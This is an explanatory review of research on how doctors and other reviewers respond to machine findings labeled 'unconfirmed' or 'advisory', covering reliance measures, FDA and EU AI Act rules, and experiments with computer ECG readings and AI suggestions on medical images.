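# How human reviewers read machine-generated findings labeled "advisory" or "unverified"

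## What an advisory label is and how its effect is measured

An advisory label is wording attached to a machine's output as a sign that the output does not settle the matter. For example, many hospital electrocardiographs, the machines that record the heart's electrical activity, print their own diagnosis above the tracing with the word "unconfirmed" beside it. Similar wording appears on facial recognition reports, on alerts in hospital records, under chatbot answers and on the screens where people supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In each case, a reviewer sees the output and makes or approves the decision. The label's official purpose is to get the reviewer to check the output before relying on it. Experimenters can learn whether reviewers check by watching what they do. Measuring whether the label improves decisions takes more care, because a label can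 change reviewers' behavior a good deal and still leave their decisions no better, or even worse.

### Kinds of label

"Unconfirmed" describes an output's status, meaning that nobody with the authority to sign off on it has done so yet. "AI-generated" names the source, and the reviewer has to work out what that implies. "This answer may be wrong" warns of possible error. Other labels give the system's confidence in each answer, as a percentage or a word such as "low". Some labels are rules that limit what the reviewer may do with an output, however good it looks. For instance, Michigan police reports state that a facial recognition match is not probable cause, the level of evidence that US police need for an arrest. Real labels often combine these types, and a chatbot disclaimer may include a source, a warning and a rule in one line.

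A label's effect depends a good deal on whether it varies from case to case. Status, source and error-warning labels are usually identical on every new output, right or wrong, so they don't help a reviewer tell which outputs are wrong. Such a label can improve decisions only indirectly, by getting the reviewer to look at evidence that does differ between good and bad outputs. A reviewer without that evidence, or without time to look at it, can do little more than trust every output slightly less or ignore the label.

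Graded confidence could in principle help reviewers more, since a low number on a wrong answer tells them where to look. The numbers have to be informative for this to work, and ideally calibrated, meaning that answers marked 70% are right about 70% of the time. A rule of use instead limits what people may do with a finding, regardless of how much they trust it, so a detective who is completely convinced by a match can still be barred from making an arrest based on it.

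### Trust, acceptance and right decisions

A label may lower a reviewer's opinion of the system, make the reviewer accept its advice less often, or change how many of the reviewer's decisions are right. None of these effects guarantees the others. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior that experimenters can observe. They point out that someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or may trust it mostly because it tends to agree with them. So a survey in which a label lowers people's trust ratings doesn't show whether the label changes their decisions or improves them.

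Over-reliance is accepting the machine's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which takes some ability to tell them apart. A label may instead produce a uniform discount, where people accept less advice, right and wrong alike, without distinguishing between them. In an experiment that counts only how often people follow the machine, this discount will still appear as an effect of the label.

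Automation bias is a tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over contrary information, including what the reviewer has seen directly. It is one cause of over-reliance, and the two are easy to confuse. A junior doctor who accepts a machine's wrong reading of a hard case has over-relied on it. But if the machine usually reads such cases better than junior doctors do, it is much less clear that the doctor was biased.

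### The usual experiment

Most researchers in this field have people judge twice. The participant looks at a case and records an answer, then sees the machine's answer and records a final one. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and it dates from research on how people take advice from other people. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 studies. Four studies showed the advice alongside the case, and some of those used both designs. To test a label, an experimenter randomly assigns participants to see the same advice with or without the label, then compares the two groups.

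The participant's first answer is needed because a final answer that matches the machine's could reflect either deference or what the participant already thought. The informative cases are those where the participant and the machine disagree at the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes for these cases. When the participant starts out wrong and the machine is right, switching to the machine's answer is correct AI reliance, and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance. When the participant starts out right and the machine is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance, and switching is over-reliance.

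Two rates summarize the four outcomes. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switched to the machine's answer when it was right and they had started out wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own initial answer when it was right and the machine's was wrong. A perfect reviewer scores 100% on both, while one who always defers to the machine scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

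Older, cruder measures are still common, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the machine's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant moved to the machine's answer. Neither accounts for who was right. Accuracy with initial disagreement does, since it is the share of initial disagreements that end in a right decision. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift toward the advice on a continuous scale. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5. Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced people but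 not whether that influence helped.

Studies define "over-reliance" in more than one way. Suppose a participant starts with a wrong answer, gets advice that gives the same wrong answer, and keeps it. An older convention counts this as over-reliance. The newer convention, used by the relative measures, excludes it because the advice didn't change the answer. Ten studies in the review follow the older convention and ten follow the newer one, so over-reliance rates from two papers may not be comparable.

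The design has weaknesses that matter for labels in particular. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Reviewers at work also often see the machine's answer with the case or before it. Participants who have already committed to an answer can compare the advice with it, and this alone may make the advice easier to resist. The design could therefore understate over-reliance among doctors who read the machine's answer first.

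### One hundred disagreements

An invented example shows the difference between a uniform discount and a useful label. A reviewer makes 100 decisions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and at first disagrees with the machine on all of them. The machine is right in 60 cases and the reviewer in 40.

With no label, the reviewer accepts the machine's advice 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. The reviewer switches to the machine's answer in 48 of the 60 cases where it is right, and keeps their own correct answer in 8 of the 40 cases where it is wrong. The reviewer therefore makes 56 right decisions.

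If a label then cuts acceptance to 50% for correct and incorrect findings alike, the reviewer makes 30 right decisions by switching and 20 by not switching, for a total of 50. The label has worked in the sense that the reviewer is more skeptical, but the reviewer makes six fewer right decisions than without it.

A different label leaves acceptance of right advice at 80% and cuts acceptance of wrong advice to 40%. The reviewer still gets 48 right by switching to the advice and now gets 24 right by keeping their original answer, for a total of 72.

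| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Switches to the machine's answer | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 80% | 80 | 56 |
| Label with a uniform discount | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Label that helps tell right from wrong | 80% | 40% | 64 | 72 |

An experimenter who recorded only switches would see a fall under both labels, and the larger fall belongs to the label that does harm.

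If *a* is the share of right advice that the reviewer accepts and *b* the share of wrong advice, the number of right decisions is

60*a* + 40(1 − *b*).

When *a* and *b* are equal, this reduces to 40 + 20*a*, which ranges from 40 to 60. A reviewer who accepts all the advice without reading it gets 60, while one who accepts 80% of right and wrong advice alike gets 56. To get above 60, a reviewer has to reject wrong advice more often than right advice, because rejecting more of both equally only lowers the result.

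Under this formula, a label raises the total only if the fall in *b*, times 40, exceeds the fall in *a*, times 60. A label that cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 80% to 40% therefore helps as long as acceptance of right advice, which also starts at 80%, stays above roughly 53%. The threshold depends on how often the machine is right. If it were right in 90 of the 100 disagreements, acceptance of wrong advice would have to fall nine times as far as acceptance of right advice to keep the total unchanged. If it were right in only 30, the uniform discount from 80% to 50% would raise the total from 38 to 50, even though the reviewer would still accept right and wrong advice at the same rate.

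Advice can change a reviewer's answer only when the reviewer and the machine disagree, so what matters is how often the machine is right in those cases. That rate can differ greatly from its overall accuracy. Suppose the reviewer and the machine are each right 90% of the time on two-way questions and err independently. They will disagree on 18 cases in 100, and the machine will be right in 9 of those, or half.

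Counting right decisions also treats all errors as equal, which they seldom are. A missed heart attack can be worse than many unnecessary tests, so a hospital might sensibly accept fewer right decisions overall in exchange for fewer dangerous errors. It would then want to know which errors the label removed as well as how many. The formula also leaves out the time spent checking.

### Labels as legal instruments

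Organizations have reasons to attach advisory labels even if the labels don't change what readers do. A label records that a human was supposed to decide, which may matter later when someone assigns blame. It can also help determine how the law classifies the machine, as in US law on medical software.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision-support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about patients, from regulation as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that the agency revised on January 6 and reissued on January 29, explains how it reads the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

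1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as electrocardiogram leads.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, whether about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
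4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

Because of the bar on images and signals, a program that reads heart tracings or X-rays is a device no matter how modestly its findings are worded. For other software, exclusion from the device definition depends mostly on the independent review requirement. Congress based that requirement on what the maker intends the professional to do, so a maker can meet it without finding out what professionals actually do. FDA narrows this gap slightly by adding that developers may in some cases need usability testing to show that their software qualifies for the exclusion.

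FDA recommends detailed labeling, and little of its advice concerns caveats. The software or its labeling should state the intended use, the intended user and the patient population. It should also identify the input data and describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, on what data and with what results. For each patient, the output should include relevant patient-specific information and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input. FDA also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader. Readers can use these details, none of which an "advisory only" label provides by itself, to check a recommendation. The notice of a missing input has the added advantage of varying from case to case.

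Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the FDA document, includes the agency's example of a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, its labeling covers purpose, users, patients and outputs, and the decision is not urgent. The program still falls short of what FDA expects because the doctor cannot tell which items from the record it used, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

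FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the independent-review test, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The agency defines automation bias as a propensity to over-rely on an automated system's suggestion, and divides the resulting errors into commission (following incorrect advice) and omission (failing to act because no prompt came). It adds that the bias grows under time pressure, citing a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings. A label might prevent an error of commission but not one of omission, where there is no output to label.

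Lawyers have disagreed about how much of this FDA kept in its January revision. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, and concludes that more software will escape device regulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and say it was unusual for FDA to make them without seeking public comment.

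FDA took both factors out of the guidance's main discussion of what counts as supporting or providing recommendations, but both appear under independent review, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The recommendations criterion still contained a reference to urgency, which the analysis described as a probable oversight. The January 29 reissue deleted such a reference, according to the revision history in Innolitics' transcript. Since software must pass all four tests, an urgent tool that fails independent review is still a device, and a sepsis alarm remains on FDA's list of examples.

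FDA used to expect software to give a list of options. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. The National Law Review analysis objects that the agency never explains how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The change matters because a single recommendation encourages the reviewer to accept it instead of choosing among options.

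FDA came closer to addressing labels directly on August 18, 2026, when it published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI. The paper touches on whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes an output less directive. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) interprets the paper to mean that it does not, but that position is not yet FDA policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents the paper as a basis for discussion, not as draft or final guidance.

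### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses automation bias as part of its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, employment and medicine. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand their capacities and limitations, monitor their operation and interpret their output correctly. Those people must also be able "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

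Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a provider could plausibly argue that a printed warning meets it, and a reviewer who is aware of the bias can still accept the next wrong answer. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of facial recognition. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, so a second person who only countersigns does not count. Under the Act, EU or national law can waive this requirement for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it would be disproportionate under that law.

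None of these rules apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules will apply to systems in the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing and hiring, from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. They will apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. An Annex III system that reaches the market before December 2, 2027, is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterward, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case.

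## Computer readings printed on electrocardiograms

Doctors were checking machine diagnoses on electrocardiograms decades before the EU drafted Article 14. An electrocardiogram (ECG) usually records ten seconds of the heart's activity from 12 viewpoints called leads. Software in the recorder filters out noise, finds the heartbeats, measures their waves and intervals, and applies rules to the measurements. It then prints short statements above the tracing, such as "sinus rhythm", the normal pattern, or "inferior infarct", a sign of damage to the lower wall of the heart. According to GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019), the company's program has existed since 1980, and by 1982 a bedside machine could produce a reading in under ten seconds.

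The guide calls this an initial interpretation, which a physician may confirm, edit or delete. It warns that a qualified physician must review the analysis and should use it only alongside the patient's history, symptoms and other tests. Philips gives a similar warning in a guide to its own software and adds that no automated analysis is completely reliable.

On the printout, these warnings are only a word or two long, and the hospital chooses the wording. *Unconfirmed Reports*, a page from the manual for a GE recorder, describes one option, in which "Unconfirmed" changes to "Confirmed" once a physician has confirmed the report. A hospital can instead have the recorder print the reviewer's name on confirmed reports and leave unconfirmed ones without a name. *Automatic Mode (ECG) Settings*, from another recorder's manual, describes a setting that turns the words "Unconfirmed report" on or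 off.

Often one person acts on a computer reading and another confirms it later. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs* describes how electronic workflows have separated ECG recording from cardiologists' assessment, often delaying the confirmed report. In the meantime, less experienced physicians increasingly interpret the tracings, and they rely more heavily on the computer. According to *ECG Management AMB, INP, and ED* (2025), an instruction sheet from the hospital system Northern Light Health, the tracing is in the patient's chart immediately, and outpatient doctors get a message later, when the final interpretation is complete. An accurate correction can therefore come too late to affect treatment.

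### Experiments with right and wrong readings

In 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti published a randomized crossover experiment with 30 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 23 tracings. One group read the first set of tracings without the computer's reading and a second, equally difficult set with it. The other group did the reverse. Two cardiologists decided which computer readings were right. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) summarize the experiment's design and results in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*.

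When the computer was right, residents who saw its reading interpreted 68% of tracings correctly, compared with 53% for those who did not, a gain of 15 percentage points. When it was wrong, seeing its reading lowered accuracy from 57% to 48%, a loss of 9 points. If those effects held elsewhere, printing the readings would increase correct interpretations as long as the computer was right more than 37.5% of the time. The residents also under-relied on the computer, since they got nearly a third of the tracings wrong even when they saw a correct reading.

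A larger experiment used fellows, who are doctors training in a subspecialty. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, recruited 15 cardiology fellows and 15 from other fields, such as oncology and gastroenterology. Each read the same 100 paper tracings three times, with four weeks between rounds, which gave 9,000 interpretations. The researchers removed the machines' readings and supplied their own proposed diagnoses in two of the rounds. One round had no proposal, one had a single proposal that was wrong half the time, and one had four proposals, exactly one right. Half the fellows did the single-proposal round first.

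Cardiology fellows agreed with 89.6% of the correct single proposals and 30.7% of the incorrect ones. The other fellows agreed with 87.5% and 42.3%, though the difference between the groups on incorrect proposals could be due to chance. Both groups could often tell correct proposals from incorrect ones. These rates overstate how much the fellows relied on the advice because they include cases where a fellow would have given the same answer unaided.

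Novotny and colleagues also estimated the odds of a correct interpretation, adjusting for specialty, experience and confidence. Compared with a wrong proposal, the odds were 1.40 times as high with no proposal and 10.87 times as high with a correct one. These ratios imply that, compared with no proposal, a correct proposal multiplied the odds by almost eight and a wrong one cut them by just under 30%. Half of the proposals were wrong by design, so fellows had more reason to be suspicious than with most real software.

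With four proposals, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.43 times as high as with a single wrong one. Novotny and colleagues suggest that several options discourage doctors from anchoring on one answer, and recommend that manufacturers print more than one. The recommendation is harder to accept because the right answer was always among the four, which made the task a multiple-choice test. Real software will sometimes offer four wrong diagnoses. This round also came last, after the fellows had seen every tracing twice.

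*Automation bias in medicine* (2018) reanalyzes the 9,000 interpretations and reports that when the proposal was wrong, accuracy dropped by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others. These drops are probably relative to accuracy with a correct proposal, since the odds ratios imply a much smaller drop relative to accuracy with no proposal. Wrong proposals also made fellows less confident and made their confidence a less reliable sign of whether they were right. According to Novotny and colleagues, the correlation between cardiology fellows' confidence and the quality of their interpretations was 0.21 with no proposal and 0.12 with a wrong one. A doctor who double-checks only when unsure will therefore miss many of these errors.

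A wrong computer reading can also affect treatment without changing how the doctor interprets the tracing. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009), 105 residents at teaching conferences reviewed a short case and a single ECG. Each resident picked a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a wrong computer reading of acute ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the rest had no computer reading. The two groups' interpretations did not differ significantly, but 30% of those with the wrong reading recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others.

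Among residents who thought the tracing showed ischemia, the figures were 54% and 25%. Perhaps they treated the printout as a second opinion that agreed with them, and so felt sure enough to recommend an invasive procedure. Southern and Arnsten conclude that studies that measure only interpretations underestimate the harm from incorrect readings. Their experiment had no group that received a correct reading, so it cannot show whether computer readings improve treatment overall.

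In a small German study, *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) told 23 physicians in the instructions that a "very good but not perfect" algorithm had produced the diagnoses they would see. This warning is the closest thing to an advisory label in these experiments. Every diagnosis was in fact correct, but physicians scored 80% on average when they saw one, so they did not always follow correct advice. With the tracing alone, they scored 56%. The warning may have made them less likely to follow the advice, but every physician received it, so the study cannot isolate its effect. Eye tracking showed that physicians spent about the same share of their viewing time on the relevant parts of the tracing with a diagnosis (32%) as without one (31%).

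### Errors that survive review

Most studies of clinical practice concern atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Software probably detects it from uneven gaps between beats and a missing P wave, the small wave that normally precedes each beat. Extra beats or a patient's movement can produce a similar pattern.

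In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012) had two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs. Of these, 1,057 involved atrial fibrillation, either real or proposed by the computer. The computer falsely diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 98 and missed it in 119. Seventeen of these 217 errors (7.8%) went uncorrected and led to inappropriate tests or treatment, though with no serious lasting harm. Bae and colleagues counted an error as corrected if a repeat computer reading fixed it, so doctors may have caught fewer than the remaining 92%.

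Other researchers found that physicians left many more of the computer's errors uncorrected. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) examined 2,298 ECGs that the computer had read as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong for 382 patients, and the ordering physician failed to correct the error for 92 of them (24%), according to the abstract as quoted on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog. In a study of 24,123 tracings, Smith and colleagues (2019) found that when conventional software was wrong about atrial fibrillation, the reading after physician review was right only 62% of the time.

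Doctors corrected the computer least often in Lindow and colleagues' study of Swedish primary care. The study covered 988 patients at 31 health centers whose ECGs the computer had read as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm that doctors treat with the same anticoagulants. The computer was wrong for 89 patients. Medical records contained the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of these, and in 36 cases (47%) the doctor had accepted the error. Twelve patients started anticoagulants that they did not need, although none had a major bleed. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

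The rates are not directly comparable, because Bae and colleagues included missed atrial fibrillation, while the Swedish and Bogun studies covered only false diagnoses of it. Skill probably also accounts for part of the difference, because the Swedish readers were primary care doctors and some of the errors were hard to spot. An older experiment by Hillson and colleagues with simulated cases, which Lindow and colleagues also describe, is consistent with this. Primary care physicians read two tracings with a wrong computer reading of the rhythm, and only 24% and 10% of them corrected it. In the same experiment, computer readings improved diagnoses overall and cut reading time by a quarter, which helps explain why hospitals keep printing them.

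### What a low rate of change means

Hospitals can easily count how often physicians edit the computer's reading, but the count is hard to interpret. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 automated reports with the final versions physicians signed at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. Physicians had changed 31.3% of the automated reports. The rate was 42.2% in 2011–12, rose to 47.6% in 2015–16 and fell to 18.4% in 2023.

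Even a trivial difference in wording counted as a change. The sample excluded reports that no physician had reviewed and those from physicians who altered more than 95% of their reports. Eight very busy readers contributed 10,000 reports each, together slightly over half the total. Nobody checked whether the original or the edited version was right.

A falling rate of change could mean that the software is improving or that physicians are checking less. Suppose the computer is wrong on 200 of 1,000 tracings and physicians correct 90% of the errors. They change 180 reports and leave 20 errors. Now suppose it is wrong on 400 and physicians correct 45%. They again change 180 reports, but leave 220 errors. More generally, if *e* is the share of readings that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong readings that physicians change and *f* the share of right readings that they change, then

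rate of change = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The hospital observes only the left-hand side. Even *c* is generous to the physicians, since someone can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may explain the decline, and newer versions did have lower rates of change, but their yearly counts show that software cannot explain all of it. Version 22 of the program produced 8,489 of the 9,600 reports from 2015–16 and 7,784 of the 11,973 from 2019–20. Even if physicians had changed every report from the other versions in the first period and none in the second, their rate of change for version 22 would have fallen from 41% to 33%. Something other than the version must have changed, such as the mix of patients, which physicians were reading or how closely they read. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for staff turnover or changes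 in hospital practice.

The edits show that many physicians were reading the tracings. They deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. They added "prolonged QT interval", a delay in the heart's electrical recovery, to 5.6% of the reports that lacked it. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%. The most senior group may have left more errors in place than the middle group, or made fewer needless edits.

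In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) had cardiologists assess tracings from 526 patients without seeing the computer's readings, and found errors in about 39% of those readings. If that rate had applied at Cedars-Sinai in 2023, the 18.4% of reports that physicians changed could have included fewer than half of those with errors. But the study tested a different machine on people with heart complaints, so the error rate at Cedars-Sinai could be much lower. To measure it, the hospital would need to reread a sample of tracings blind, including some whose reports had not been changed.

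### The effect of the word "unconfirmed"

There appears to be no published experiment that gave doctors the same computer readings with and without the word "unconfirmed". The experiments on ECGs varied whether a reading was present and whether it was correct. The studies of practice took place where physicians were expected to check the computer's readings. They show that errors still went uncorrected, but they do not measure the label's effect. Swedish doctors accepted 47% of false diagnoses, for example, but they might have accepted the same share or more without any warning.

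A label such as "unconfirmed" may be of little help if it appears on both correct and incorrect readings, especially when the computer has missed something. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a study of 200 tracings recorded before patients reached the hospital, half of them showing a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. The software identified 58 of the 100 heart attacks. For the other 42, one of the most common outputs was "abnormal ECG unconfirmed", which gives a paramedic reason to doubt the reading but doesn't indicate that the patient may be having a heart attack.

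An experiment would be fairly simple to run, because some recorders already let users switch the word off. A hospital could randomly assign recorders to print it or leave it out, then have cardiologists reread a sample of tracings blind. Given what Southern and Arnsten found, the hospital would need to track treatment as well as interpretations. It would also need to count both the correct computer readings that doctors rejected and the incorrect ones they accepted.

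## Wrong AI suggestions shown to readers of medical images

Readers of medical images often follow wrong suggestions, even after many years in practice. Two teams studying this problem in radiology came closer to testing labels directly than electrocardiography researchers have. In both experiments, physicians read chest X-rays alongside advice, and the researchers varied how they described the advice but not its content. One team attributed it to either an AI or a human radiologist. The other told radiologists that the AI's results would either stay in the patient's file or not be saved.

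### How far accuracy falls

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

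The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The last column is calculated from the other two, weighted for 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Someone who copies every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

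The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in practice according to Inside Precision Medicine, did about as well as someone copying every suggestion. The moderately experienced and inexperienced readers did worse. All three groups gave a wrong answer on nearly a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right, so they relied on the system too little as well as too much. Inexperienced readers were the most easily led to choose a category that was too high, averaging 4.0 on a measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

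The inexperienced readers may have thought it sensible to defer to the AI. They rated its accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. They overrated the AI, though they were right to doubt themselves if they read mammograms badly without help.

Every reader had suggestions throughout, so these figures do not measure the harm from a wrong suggestion. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers presumably combines the accuracy gained from right suggestions with the accuracy lost to wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the figures may not apply to products in use. The simulated AI was also wrong on three mammograms in ten, which may have made readers unusually wary, as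 in the ECG experiment with fellows.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study, compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it was 63% both times, but each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that false marks don't affect very experienced readers.

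Readers may change an answer after seeing the AI's because it pointed to something they had missed. In a 2026 mammography study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for each change. When they changed the category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as they cited trusting the AI more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A label that makes readers look again could preserve changes prompted by overlooked findings while discouraging those based on trust, but a label that makes readers discount the AI would reduce both.

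### The same advice from an AI and from a radiologist

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of a source label on 265 physicians in the United States and Canada. The group included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists. Each physician reviewed eight cases online, each with an X-ray, a short history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

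Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning system, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions gave the source a performance record "on par with experts in the field", so the label changed the stated source of the advice but not the source's stated quality.

Physicians rated the advice on a seven-point scale for agreement, usefulness, trust and whether they would consult the source again. Radiologists rated it about half a point lower when it appeared to come from the AI, and about one point lower when it was wrong. Physicians in the other specialties rated the AI's advice 0.22 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

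The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues counted physicians as correct if they accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, whatever alternative they proposed, so acceptance rates can be calculated from the accuracy figures. These imply that radiologists accepted about 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. The other physicians accepted less of the right advice (about 75%) and more of the wrong advice (about 62%). The label's effect also did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so there is no sign that it helped physicians tell them apart.

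Radiologists' lower opinion of the AI's advice did not clearly make them less likely to follow it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what radiologists thought. Alternatively, the physicians may have believed the description of the AI as "on par with experts". That would have given them no reason to follow it less than an expert, and would have offset any doubt raised by the name CHEST-AI.

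The experiment also does not rule out a moderate effect on decisions. For radiologists, the 95% confidence interval includes odds of a correct diagnosis about twice as high with advice from one source as with advice from the other. Physicians spent only 10 to 15 minutes on the task, and none made diagnoses without advice.

Gaube and colleagues also classified individual physicians, calling the 28% of radiologists who followed both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible". Another 28% rejected both. If every radiologist had tossed a coin to decide whether to follow each piece of wrong advice, 25% would be expected to follow both and 25% to reject both. Two cases with wrong advice per person are too few to show that these are different types of radiologist, or to identify those who most need a warning.

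Elnaeem's 2026 review, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, appears to misreport this experiment. Elnaeem writes that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice "even when told that the system was unreliable", which would be strong evidence against warning labels. However, the only chest X-ray experiment in the review's reference list is the one by Gaube and colleagues, who did not tell physicians that the system was unreliable.

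### Seeing the AI's answer first

Physicians in that experiment saw the advice along with the X-ray. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, and worry that automatic advice could lead doctors to search for evidence that supports it. If so, the timing of the advice might matter more than its label.

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested the order directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), a preprint of a study that Nature Medicine published on August 4, 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 images and wrong about two. In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diseases in 12 images. The AI got between nine and ten of these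 right on average.

Some participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The others saw the suggestion first, answered, and reconsidered after it disappeared. The AI's answer came in four formats: only a prediction and the system's confidence, a heat map of the relevant skin, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Among laypeople, the deferential share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's prediction came first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group given written explanations. Neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment for participants' backgrounds. The adjusted increase for physicians given written explanations was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval −4.4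 to 28.6). Order made almost no difference for physicians given predictions without explanations.

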